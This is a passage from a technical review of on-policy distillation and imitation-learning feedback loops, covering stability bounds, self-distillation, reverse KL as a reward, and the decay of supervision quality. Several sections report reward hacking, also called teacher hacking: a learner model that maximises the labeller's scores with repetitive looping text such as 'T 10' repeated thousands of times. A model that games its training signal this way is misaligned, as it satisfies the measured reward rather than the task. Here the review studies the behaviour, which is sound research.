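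The three-state chain has a gain of zero once the learner has trained off track, but adding the assumed spread of wrong labels changes that. When B receives about 10% of slips, raising its share by one point adds about 1.4 points to $\eta$. If each point of $\eta$ then added one point to B's share of the next round's slips, the gain would be about 1.4 and a small rise would grow. The growth would eventually stop because a learner that spends more time in B spends less time in G, where slips begin. The gain would drop below 1 once B received about a fifth of slips, and $\eta$ would settle near 39%. A gain above 1 at the start therefore doesn't mean the learner ends up permanently in the blind spot.

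### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of loop for predictions that affect what they predict. In one example, a bank charges a high interest rate to loan applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In the paper's simplest worked example, a model assigns a weight $w$ to a single feature, and each retraining follows the loop-gain formula, $w_{\text{next}}=\mu+gw$, where $\mu$ is the feature's true effect and $g$ is the strength of the feedback. With $\mu=0.2$ and $g=0.25$, the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.25 to 0.2625 and settles at 0.267, a third above the true effect.

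With many parameters, the gain becomes the ratio $L/c$. Moving the learner's parameters by one unit changes the states it visits, which changes the slope of the training loss by at most $L$. The curvature $c$ is the lowest rate at which that slope changes as the parameters move away from the best fit. Retraining moves the parameters to the new best fit, where the slope is zero. It has to undo a change in slope of at most $L$, and each unit of movement undoes at least $c$, so the parameters move by at most $L/c$ units.

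If $L/c<1$, each retraining moves the learner less than the one before, and the sequence converges to a policy that further retraining doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for retraining on only the latest round's data, where $L$ is the product of how far the data shift when the model changes and how strongly the slope depends on the data. They also show that convergence can fail if the ratio reaches 1 or if the loss is convex but its curvature has no positive lower bound. With a stricter limit on how far the data may shift, they prove convergence when the model takes a single gradient step on each round's data. On-policy distillation, which makes one update per batch, is closer to this variant.

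DAgger keeps its old data. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, analyse a family of methods that includes DAgger and arrive at the same ratio, which they call the stability constant $\theta=L/c$. The 2011 theorem guarantees only that some learner in the sequence is good, but many practitioners use the last one. If $\theta<1$, the last learner converges too, and the bound on its excess loss after $N$ rounds shrinks like $N^{2(\theta-1)}$. Running ten times as many rounds reduces the bound by a factor of 10 when $\theta=0.5$, but only 1.6 when $\theta=0.9$.

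Cheng and Boots give an example in which DAgger-style training diverges when $\theta>1$. The learner starts at state 0 and takes two steps, using the same number $x$ as its action at both. The first action takes it to state $\theta x$, and the loss is the squared difference between that state and the second action. The labeller's action always equals the current state, so its loss is always zero. The learner could also achieve zero loss by choosing $x=0$.

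Suppose $\theta=10$ and the learner starts with $x=1$. It reaches state 10, where the label is 10, so the next learner chooses 10. That learner reaches state 100, where the label is 100. The third learner chooses the average of the two labels, 55, and the fourth chooses 220. Retraining on the latest label alone would give 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With $\theta=0.5$, both methods converge to zero, but averaging all the labels is slower. Old data slow the movement in either direction here, but they don't change the threshold.

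They can help more when the loop overshoots. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, whereas averaging all the outcomes so far would bring it to one half.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on the ratio and derives stability from the no-regret property alone. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that this result applies to a mixture in which one model is drawn at random from all the rounds, and that getting close to stability can take many rounds. Ross and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for a learner drawn at random in this way, so neither result establishes that the last learner is stable.

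Sharing control with the labeller can also stabilise the loop, although the labeller's share may need to be impractically large. Cheng and Boots show that if the labeller acts with probability $q$ at each step of a $T$-step run, the stability constant falls to at most $(1-q^T)\theta$. For $\theta=2$ and $T=100$, $q$ must be above 99.3% to bring this bound below 1. Their other remedy is to add the labeller's own demonstrations to the training loss with a large enough weight, which increases the curvature.

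None of these conditions determines whether the learner settles somewhere safe. In the diverging example, the labeller is never wrong, so $\eta$ is zero in every round while the learner keeps getting worse. In the three-state chain, the learner settles after one retraining and then spends 16.4% of its time in the blind spot. A small stability constant is evidence against a runaway, but it doesn't rule out concentration. A small constant is also hard to establish for a neural network, because convexity is again missing and the visited states can change abruptly when one action changes.

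### Labellers that share weights with the learner

In on-policy self-distillation, one language model is both learner and labeller. The labeller's advantage is extra input, such as a worked solution, which researchers call privileged information. Retraining the learner also changes the labeller, so training in one round affects how the model labels in the next, which doesn't happen with a fixed labeller.

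If the labeller is retrained between rounds, $\eta$ can rise even if the learner keeps visiting the same states. Suppose the old labeller is wrong on 4% of the states the old learner visited and 5% of those the new learner visits, while the retrained labeller is wrong on 9% of the new learner's states. The change in visits accounts for one percentage point of the rise, and the change in labeller accounts for four. The ceiling that the labeller's error rate places on $\eta$ also changes between rounds, because retraining changes that error rate.

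Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, identify a problem that exists even before the labeller moves. Let $P_T(\cdot\mid r)$ be the labeller's next-token distribution when it has seen solution $r$, $\bar P_T$ its average over possible solutions, and $P_S$ the learner's distribution. The forward-KL training loss splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_T(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P_S)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\bar P_T\,\|\,P_S)+I(Y;R),$$

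where $I(Y;R)$ measures how much the labeller's next token depends on the solution it has seen. The learner never sees the solution, so it can't reduce this term. If a problem has two equally likely solutions and the labeller always begins with the one it was given, the learner can do no better than 50% on each opening, and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, remains.

The gradient of this leftover term averages to zero across solutions. But training uses one solution at a time, and Yang and colleagues argue that the individual gradients accumulate and train the model to guess the hidden solution from the problem. In their experiment, validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 updates and then fell. Over 100 updates, the model also increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had not received.

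If the learner and labeller share weights, this could become a feedback loop. The labeller can also use the features that help the learner guess the solution, so its predictions may come to depend more strongly on the solution it is given, making the individual pulls larger. Each update reduces the learner's gap to the labeller as it was before the update, but it also changes the labeller, which can widen the gap again. Freezing the labeller at its starting weights breaks the loop but limits the learner to what the initial model can teach.

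The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the leak. The argument that dependence on the solution keeps growing assumes that training tends to retain the harmful changes, which Yang and colleagues make plausible but don't measure directly. According to their analysis, a frozen labeller leaks too, so rising leakage alone doesn't show that shared weights are responsible. Plain self-distillation may also have been unstable partly because, in their main comparison, it ran at ten times the learning rate of their proposed method. The loop concerns leaked information, so it isn't evidence that visits concentrate in blind spots.

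Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested the link more directly by varying how often the labeller copies the learner's weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The labeller scored each response using extra context, which was another response that had reached the right answer when one was available.

When the labeller copied the learner after every update, responses grew past 8,000 tokens by update 10, and the run stopped at update 16. Copying every second update gave a test accuracy of 22.5% after 100 updates. Intervals from 3 to 20 updates gave between 59.6% and 67.3%, with no clear trend. Copying every 50 updates gave 75.5%, and never copying gave 69.7%. The average KL between learner and labeller predicted accuracy poorly. It was lower in the run that scored 22.5% than in the run that copied every third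 update and scored 67.3%.

Copying the learner into the labeller every 50 updates worked best over 100 updates but failed in longer training. Accuracy fell from 74.4% at update 187 to zero at update 189 and did not recover. Guo and colleagues trace this to the copy at update 150, when the learner's outputs were unusually random. The labeller then trained the learner toward that state, and later copies preserved the damage. The collapse occurred with all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology, but not in the physics or tool-use runs. A version that copies the learner only after its reward has improved and its response lengths look normal ended at 80.6% in chemistry, compared with 72.5% for a labeller frozen from the start.

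These runs are good evidence that copying the learner into the labeller can make errors compound, because the copying schedule was what changed. But accuracy was measured without checking individual labels against a reference expert, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from worse labels and how much from the learner reaching worse states.

Many systems avoid abrupt copies by moving the labeller's weights a small fraction of the way towards the learner's at each update, so that the labeller is a moving average of the learner. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training diverged when the learner was its own labeller, was stable but weaker with a frozen labeller, and worked best with a moving average. *PE-OPSD* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image generation. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*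 (2026) found that a frozen labeller beat a moving average. Responses in that study became shorter and more confident, and its proposed explanation is that a confident learner produces a still more confident labeller.

The labeller's update rate may explain some of the disagreement. The best setting in *PE-OPSD* moved the labeller by 0.1% per update, so after 500 updates about 61% of its weight average still came from the original model. The moving average that performed worse than a frozen labeller used 5% per update, which leaves less than 1% of the original after 100 updates. The tasks and models also differ. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, lists comparing update rules with the privileged information held fixed as an open problem.

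## When the labeller in effect scores the learner's own actions

A labeller that never changes can still draw a learner towards its errors, depending on how training uses its output. In DAgger, the labeller outputs a target action, and training makes the learner more likely to take that action, whatever the learner did. The output can instead be a score for the action the learner took, which training then makes more or less likely. If a car brakes where the planner would have swerved, the target is "swerve", while a low score for braking makes braking less likely but doesn't specify a replacement.

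A learner trained on target actions can stray into states where the labeller is wrong, and wrong targets can keep it there. But the targets teach it to go there only if the labeller itself outputs an action that leads there. Training on scores can lead the learner there even through actions the labeller would hardly ever output, because such an action can gain probability if it scores better than the others the learner tried.

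### Reverse KL as a reward

Reverse KL, the usual loss in on-policy distillation, works as a score. Thinking Machines uses it to grade the learner's own responses token by token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, make the connection explicit by splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two parts. For a prefix $h$ and next token $a$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)\big]+H(\pi_S),$$

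where $H(\pi_S)=-\sum_a\pi_S(a\mid h)\log\pi_S(a\mid h)$ is the learner's entropy, which is larger when the learner spreads its probability over more tokens. Minimising reverse KL therefore means maximising a reward, the log-probability the labeller gives to the learner's token, plus a bonus for variety. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes the same loss as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward and a penalty for moving away from a reference model have equal weight.

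Computing the full sum over a large vocabulary at every prefix is expensive, so many systems use only the token the learner sampled. The gradient takes a simple form because the learner's probabilities always add up to one, which makes the average of $\nabla\log\pi_S$ zero:

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[A(h,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_S(a\mid h)\big],\qquad A(h,a)=\log\pi_T(a\mid h)-\log\pi_S(a\mid h).$$

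The number $A$, called the advantage, raises the probability of the sampled token when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. In the earlier example with two sensible tokens and a poor one, the labeller gave them probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, while student B gave them 30%, 30% and 40%. Each sensible token therefore scores +0.50 and the poor one scores −3.69. Averaged over the tokens B samples, the score is −1.18, which is minus the reverse KL.

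This average can't be above zero, because KL is never negative. It reaches zero at any prefix where the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token, whether or not the text makes sense. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that these scores reflect the labeller's local preference, not a verified outcome.

Forward KL uses the labeller's distribution as a target. Its update pushes up each token in proportion to the labeller's probability for it, including tokens the learner didn't sample. At any single prefix, both losses have the same optimum, which is the labeller's distribution. But the learner's distribution changes differently during training under each loss, and the final result differs if training stops early or the learner can't match the labeller exactly.

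### A better labeller can make the learner worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a gradient descent step on the reverse KL can reduce the learner's reward even when the labeller's reward is higher than the learner's. Their example is a three-armed bandit, which has one state and three actions. The table gives each policy's probabilities, then the rate at which the learner's probabilities change under a very small natural gradient step. A natural gradient step measures distance by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters. The target loss is forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL.

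| Action | Reward | Learner | Labeller | Change with reverse KL | Change with target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | +0.128 | +0.250 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −0.643 | −0.400 |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | +0.515 | +0.150 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.050 |

Both steps make the bad action more likely, since the labeller takes it more often than the learner does. Both also take probability away from the mediocre action, which is worth half a point, so the learner's average score falls unless at least half of that probability goes to the excellent action. The target loss moves 62.5% of it there, but reverse KL moves only 20%, because it scales each action's change by the learner's current probability of taking that action, and the learner rarely takes the excellent one.

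Repeated small steps eventually bring the learner to the labeller's distribution. Before then, its expected reward falls to about 0.232, and its probability of taking the bad action peaks near 69%, so for a while it makes the labeller's characteristic mistake more often than the labeller does (65%). The single state is also a blind spot if the reference expert rejects the bad action, because the bad action is the labeller's most probable choice.

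A constructed example shows that this can happen but not how often. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) similarly concludes that on-policy distillation in general can raise or lower average reward, depending on whether the labeller's actions help the learner. The guarantee that Agrawal and colleagues prove for the target loss assumes that the visited states stay fixed and that the learner can represent a small move towards the labeller.

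### From scoring actions to scoring states

With only one state, the bandit can't show a learner moving towards states the labeller overrates. In a longer task, the learner's action also determines what the labeller scores next. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact gradient of reverse KL over a whole response, in which each token's weight includes the advantages of all later tokens. A token therefore gets credit for leading to prefixes where the learner and labeller agree. Repetitive text is one example. Once a phrase has appeared fifty times, both models may be nearly certain that it will appear again, so each further repeat scores close to zero, which is the highest possible average.

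Agrawal and colleagues give a two-step example in which the learner first chooses between a, b and c, and can't fully match the labeller after a. The exact gradient lowers a's probability from 1/3 to 1/5 and raises b's from 1/3 to 2/5. The learner benefits because they place the reward on b. If the reward were on a, the same update would reduce the learner's reward by two-fifths, because the update depends on agreement with the labeller, not on the reward.

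Their own method adds this future credit to the target loss. A target loss can therefore act as a score on the actions that led to a state, and choosing forward KL doesn't by itself remove the attraction. In their science experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 76.1% after five hours, compared with 73.0% for a reverse-KL method, so the risk didn't prevent an overall gain there.

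Most on-policy distillation treats the sampled text as fixed, which drops the future terms, so nothing directly rewards the learner for entering a loop. Training can still favour loops indirectly, through shared weights or weak correction. Because the weights are shared, making repetition more likely after one prefix can make it more likely after others. Correction is weak when most advantages are negative because, as Cui and colleagues point out, training then mainly lowers probabilities, and the tokens with the least negative scores lose the least probability.

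Averaging over the tokens in a response can weaken the correction further. A response with 200 ordinary tokens that score −0.5 on average, followed by 8,000 looping tokens that score −0.001, has an overall average of −0.013. That is far better than the −0.5 of an ordinary 1,000-token response. Cui's team averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses. Under that rule, each token that led into the loop has a weight of 1/8,200 within its response, compared with 1/1,000 for a token in the ordinary one.

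### A successful run and a collapsed one

Cui and colleagues used three pairs of language models, training the learner in each on mathematics problems while keeping the labeller frozen. Two pairs had the same learner, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their labellers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, were produced by further reinforcement learning on that model. In the third pair, Qwen3-4B labelled the text of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model with no instruction training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) had already reported a collapse in this setting, and Cui's team reproduced it.

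Each run lasted 100 rounds. In every round, the learner wrote 256 responses, and the team updated it twice. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens in the first two pairs and 8,192 in the third. The table compares the JustRL and Qwen3-4B runs on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A truncated answer is one that hit the length limit.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
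|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL labeller | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its learner before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its learner after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B labeller | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its learner before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its learner after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first learner came close to its labeller's accuracy. Only 0.6% of the second learner's answers finished before the length limit, and more than a third of the rest were severely repetitive. Yet its accuracy also rose, by 5.2 percentage points. With so few finished answers, nearly all the correct ones must have contained the solution and then run on. The training loss converged as smoothly as in the successful run, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy and loss would have missed the problem.

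Even the successful training seems to have selected among solutions the learner could already find. The team collected 256 answers per problem before and after training and checked doubtful cases by hand. The initial learner solved 73 of the 90 problems at least once, compared with 65 after training with JustRL and 63 with DeepScaleR. This drop is partly an artefact, because the initial learner had up to 1,024 attempts on disputed problems. Still, no problem was solvable only after training. Training instead made the learner more reliable, raising the success rate on 90.6% of the solvable problems with JustRL and 84.4% with DeepScaleR. A score can only strengthen an action that the learner tries, so the outcome depends on which of the learner's existing habits score well.

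### What scored well before training began

Cui and colleagues took responses from each initial learner, averaged the advantage over the tokens in each response, and sorted the responses by that average into ten equal groups. With JustRL, responses in the higher groups were more often correct and closer in length to the labeller's own. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy was close to zero even in the highest group, and responses in the higher groups were longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. One response in the highest group, to a question about the length of a morning walk, consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated more than 2,000 times.

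The team made the ranking before any distillation, so the high scores for looping text could have caused the collapse but can't have resulted from it. Larger labellers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, led to a similar failure.

This problem doesn't show up in the labeller's own writing. Qwen3-4B truncated 2.1% of its own answers, and none were severely repetitive. The usual test of having it solve problems would show a competent model, because it hardly ever writes the kind of text that it scores badly. Zhang and colleagues observed the same contrast more directly in a similar pair with Qwen3-8B as the labeller. It rarely looped when it started from the original problem, but it looped more often when it continued the learner's text from around where the learner's repetition began. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues more generally that labels lose reliability along the learner's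 own responses.

In a second measurement, Cui's team tested whether the learner had absorbed these preferences or had drifted at random. They took the tenth of initial responses with the highest advantage and the tenth with the lowest, and measured how much less likely each set had become under the trained learner. The selection gap is the difference between the two, on a logarithmic scale, and is positive when the low-scoring responses lost more probability than the high-scoring ones. The gap reached 0.07 in the JustRL run and about 26 in the Qwen3-4B run.

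The collapsed learner had therefore followed its scores far more strongly than the successful one. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward at the expense of what it should stand for. In distillation, researchers also use the term teacher hacking. The evidence for reward hacking here is the gap together with the earlier ranking, which shows that following the scores meant favouring bad text. The gap alone would not be enough, because any learner that follows its scores will show a positive gap.

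### Removing the truncated responses from training

If the scores on bad text caused the collapse, removing those scores should prevent it. Cui and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B run with the same labeller, data and training settings, but masked truncated or failed responses out of the loss. The masked run began much like the original, then recovered as the original collapsed. Its average accuracy over the AIME problems and a second competition, AMC 2023, ended at 13.24%, against 10.16% without masking. The gain was 2.58 points with the 30-billion-parameter labeller but only 0.51 with the 8-billion one. With the 8-billion labeller, accuracy also fell slightly on two of the three AIME years, but those falls amount to one and two answers out of 120. Both the falls and the 0.51-point gain are weak evidence.

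In the other intervention, warm-up, the learner first had supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. It rarely produced looping text at the start and never collapsed. Its final average was 16.38%, 6.22 points above the original run. But it also started out more accurate, so the gain can't be attributed to removing loops alone.

Masking is the more informative test for drift. In the original run, the learner was updated using scores from its own truncated responses, and later rounds contained more truncated responses. Masking removed those responses from the updates, and the learner recovered. This is good evidence of compounding across rounds, because a single, completed shift would not depend on further training on the truncated responses. However, only about 10% of responses still contributed to training in the masked run with Qwen3-4B, so masking greatly reduced the amount of training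 as well as changing its content. A run that dropped the same number of responses at random would separate the two effects.

Cui and colleagues limit their claims to small models and mathematical reasoning, and they present the interventions as tests of their explanation, not as general remedies. They didn't compare individual labels with a reference expert's, so we can't calculate $\eta$ from the runs. But few reference experts would accept another "T 10", and the share of text like this clearly rose.

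### A mismatch in how responses end

Zhang and colleagues explain a very similar collapse more specifically. Their learner was also Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and their labeller was Qwen3-8B. The two models use different special tokens to end a response. The labeller gives the learner's end token almost no probability, so ending a response brings a very large penalty. When JustRL-1.5B labelled the same learner's text, one end token had an advantage of about −22.5. Such penalties suppress the learner's end token, and the learner almost never samples the labeller's end token, so it doesn't learn to use that one instead. Without a way to stop, it writes longer responses and reaches repetitive text where the labeller is unreliable too.

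They tested this by treating the two end tokens as equivalent when computing the advantage. The share of training responses that hit the length limit fell from 95% to 25%, and the average response length in validation fell from 7,234 to 3,939 tokens. Keeping the tokens distinct but ignoring the gradient wherever the learner ended a response worked about as well. A large penalty did little harm when applied to five ordinary tokens, such as "So" and "The", in separate runs. The learner stopped using the penalised token, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

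Agreement between the models hardly reflected this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the labeller's probability fell on tokens in both models' top 16, and found 98.8% in the collapsed run and 98.9% in the run with matched end tokens. The failure also didn't depend on scoring a single sampled token. With reverse KL computed over 16 candidate tokens at each prefix, the share of responses at the limit still rose from 14% to 100% over 200 updates. This fits the view that the problem comes from weighting updates by the learner's own probabilities.

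The same mismatch may have affected Cui's collapsed run, since its models come from the same family. A truncated response contains no end token and so avoids the penalty, which could be one reason truncated responses ranked so highly before training. Warm-up fits either explanation, because fine-tuning could also have taught the learner the labeller's end token. The effect of masking is harder to explain through end tokens alone. Masking keeps finished responses in training, and those receive the penalty, so the learner should still have lost its ability to stop. Running Cui's pair with matched end tokens but no masking would show how much of the collapse remains without the penalty.

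## Whether labels get worse along the learner's own trajectories

Looping text is an extreme case. Ordinary wrong answers are far more common, and a labeller could become less reliable on those too as the learner's text makes up more of its input.

To test whether labels get worse along the learner's own trajectories, researchers have the learner write the first part of an answer and the labeller write the rest. A program then checks the final result. Researchers repeat the test with longer first parts to measure how often the labeller completes the answer correctly as the learner writes more of it.

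*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports such a curve for AIME problems. The learner was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the labeller was the 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. Completion accuracy fell steadily as the learner's part grew, an effect the paper calls supervision fidelity decay. The team summarised the curve with the formula

$$C(t)=b+\frac{A}{1+e^{k(t-t^*)}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the learner's part in thousands of tokens, $b$ is the floor that accuracy approaches, $A$ is the total fall, $k$ is the steepness and $t^*$ is the midpoint. With their fitted values, accuracy is 70% with no learner text, 59% after 7,000 tokens and 48% after 14,000.

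Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had a learner (Qwen3-1.7B) and its labeller (Qwen3-4B) continue each other's partial answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Working alone, the learner solved 73.8% of the problems and the labeller solved 85.8%. The labeller's accuracy fell the later it took over from the learner, while the learner's accuracy rose the more of the labeller's answer it was given.

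Some of this fall results from how the test is set up. The score is 85.8% when the labeller writes the whole answer, and 73.8% when the learner does. Any two models with these scores would produce a curve that drops 12 points from one end to the other. The timing of the drop is informative, because a labeller that corrected the learner's mistakes would stay near 85.8% until almost the end.

Completion accuracy also differs from label accuracy, because the labeller never takes control in training. The handover estimates how well the labeller does when it takes over from a state the learner has reached, which is close to the quantity $Q^{\pi^*}$ in the DAgger theorem. One bad token can ruin a 5,000-token completion, an error rate of only 0.02%, so a completion accuracy of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of labels are wrong.

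### Long answers and wrong answers

The decline may come from errors in the learner's answer rather than from its length. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, sorted the learner's answers into correct and incorrect ones before running the handover. They used Qwen3 models of several sizes and problems from four mathematics collections. Completion accuracy fell markedly on incorrect answers as the learner's part grew, but stayed level or improved on correct ones. It fell on incorrect answers even though the labeller, which was the same model as the learner, had a reference solution added to its input.

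Mistakes in the text therefore seem to matter more than its length. But sorting answers by outcome also guarantees that the two curves eventually separate, since a finished correct answer scores 100% and a finished incorrect one scores 0%. To find where the groups separate, Wang and colleagues averaged the labeller's entropy from the start of the answer up to each position. The two averages were almost the same at first, then became higher for the incorrect answers. This fits the idea that labels are sound early in a wrong answer and get worse later, although entropy measures uncertainty, not error.

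Another weakness of the AIME curve is that it plots accuracy against the number of tokens. Only answers of at least 14,000 tokens can supply a 14,000-token opening, and these tend to come from problems that are hard for the learner, and perhaps for the labeller too. Unless the same problems supply openings at every length, completion accuracy can fall as openings get longer even if label quality stays the same. Zu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the learner's part as a fraction of its answer, so every answer can contribute to every point.

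Disagreement between the two models does not simply grow along an answer. Zu and colleagues found that their average reverse-KL loss was highest near the start and then declined, both before and after training. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used different models and found more extreme gaps at several later positions. Both findings can be true if the models agree on most late tokens but disagree more strongly on a few.

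A small gap late in an answer isn't evidence of good labels. Zu's team tested how useful the labels were by training on only part of each response. Training on the first fifth gave better results than training on the whole response, and training on the last fifth gave worse results. The learner evidently learned less from the late labels, but they may have been just as accurate, because the first fifth often sets the approach for the rest.

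### Confidence stands in for correctness

The theory in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* measures the quality of a label by the labeller's peak probability (the probability of its most likely next token), not by completion accuracy. In the AIME test, peak probability fell along with completion accuracy as the learner's part of the text grew, and it stayed higher when the labeller continued its own text. It jumped as soon as the labeller took over, but by less after about 14,000 tokens than after about 2,000.

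A lower peak probability usually means a smaller margin, which slows learning but doesn't make the labeller's first choice wrong. The peak can also be close to 100% in a blind spot. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a learner was stuck in a repetition loop, and the labeller still agreed with it on the repeated tokens. Text like this would count as well supervised if judged by peak probability.

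The paper's training method adds a reward for tokens that lead to a higher peak at the next position. With a reward weight of 1, the learner scored 46.7% on AIME 2024. With a weight of 10, its score fell to 37.1%, and it tended to write repetitive text that raised the labeller's confidence without solving the problem. *Correcting or Continuing?* reports a similar conflict for rewritten prompts, where a reward based on the labeller's likelihood had a rank correlation of −0.41 with correctness.

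Low confidence can also be harmless. Suppose the labeller gives about 10% probability to each of ten sensible tokens and 0.0001% to a nonsensical one. Its peak probability is only 10%, but if the learner gives the nonsensical token 30%, that token's advantage is about −12.6, which is a very strong correction. We therefore can't infer from a falling peak how often labels are wrong, or even whether they still correct serious mistakes.

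The decline also depends on which models are paired. When the labeller was a further-trained version of the learner's own base model, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* found that the learner's tokens stayed within the labeller's usual range at updates 0, 40 and 80. When the models had different origins, the learner often wrote tokens that the labeller gave low probability, even before distillation began.

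### When a tool call fails

In ordinary text, the prefix grows one token at a time, but a tool call can change it abruptly. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, trained small language models to write Python code, run it and continue from the output. If the code fails or calculates the wrong quantity, a block of misleading text that neither the learner nor the labeller wrote enters the prefix at once.

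The team measured the gap between learner and labeller over 800 runs. The gap grew gradually in text-only reasoning but widened sharply after erroneous tool calls, especially when several occurred in a row. On runs with errors, the labeller's entropy also rose at later steps and varied more from run to run. The drift isn't always permanent, since some learners corrected a mistake and moved back towards the labeller in later steps.

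Gaps and entropy can't establish that the labels after a failed call were wrong, but another comparison tests whether those labels were useful. With a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, dropping every label after the first failed call lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 34.7% to 31.9%, and the score fell on all four. These labels were therefore still useful on balance, which makes sense because they are the ones that can teach recovery. Gradually reducing their weight worked better than keeping or dropping them all, so they had probably lost some value.

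### The vicious-cycle argument

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the decline along an answer also makes training worse from one update to the next:

1. Far into an answer, the labeller's output no longer separates good tokens from bad ones.
2. Training therefore doesn't improve the learner at those positions.
3. The learner's uncorrected text takes the labeller further from the kind of text it was trained on.
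4. At the next update, useful labels run out earlier in the answer, and the uncorrected part grows.

This would be compounding across rounds, and the paper concludes that it limits the length of the reasoning chains that distillation can teach. The main evidence is a second handover curve, measured after distillation. The last three columns below come from putting lengths into the fitted formula.

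| Learner | Midpoint (tokens) | Floor | No learner text | After 7,000 tokens | After 14,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 7,430 | 41% | 70% | 59% | 48% |
| After distillation | 7,040 | 23% | 70% | 50% | 31% |

In the paper's theory, the boundary of useful supervision is the last position where the quality of supervision exceeds a fixed minimum. If that minimum is a completion accuracy of 50%, the fitted curves show a large change in the boundary, from about 12,400 tokens before distillation to 7,100 after. The paper treats the midpoint as the boundary, but the midpoint is a poor measure of it and moved by only 390 tokens, or about 5%.

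Most of it comes from the lower floor, which also depends most on the choice of problems. In the paper's main experiments, distillation from a different labeller raised the same learner's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 45.8%. If every answer counted equally, handing over finished answers would give about the same score as the learner alone. The 23% floor is far below 45.8%, which suggests that the longest openings came mostly from problems the trained learner was failing.

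Distillation could then lower the curve without making any label worse. Suppose half of the 14,000-token openings come from moderately hard problems, which the labeller completes correctly 70% of the time, and half from very hard ones, which it completes correctly 26% of the time, for an average of 48%. If the trained learner finishes the moderately hard problems in fewer tokens, only the very hard ones still reach 14,000 tokens, and completion accuracy at that length drops to 26%.

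Even if the labels did get worse, two measurements can't distinguish compounding from a single shift, and the paper acknowledges that they don't form a full training trajectory. It notes that all four fitted parameters moved in the predicted direction, but two of those changes are nearly equivalent. The top of the curve stayed at about 76%, so a lower floor meant a larger total fall.

The argument also conflates drift within one answer with drift across rounds. If a learner lost the labeller's help at around 7,000 tokens in every round, drift within each answer would be severe, but the loop gain would be zero. Estimating the gain would require handover curves from several successive versions of the learner on the same problems.

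If labels late in long answers did serious damage, training on longer responses should also reduce accuracy. The paper's results are weak evidence that it does. Raising the length limit in training from 16,000 to 39,000 tokens lowered average accuracy over three years of AIME problems from 37.4% to 35.1%, a small drop measured on only 90 problems.

### A sign error in the proof

The paper supports step 3 with a proposition about reverse KL. It claims that when the labeller's distribution becomes nearly uniform, training sharpens the learner's distribution around the tokens it already prefers, which takes the text further from anything the labeller would write. The sign is wrong. If the labeller gives every token in a vocabulary $\mathcal V$ the same probability, $1/|\mathcal V|$, then

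$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{1/|\mathcal V|}=\log|\mathcal V|-H(\pi_S).$$

The first term is constant, so minimising the KL means maximising the learner's entropy $H(\pi_S)$, which flattens its distribution.

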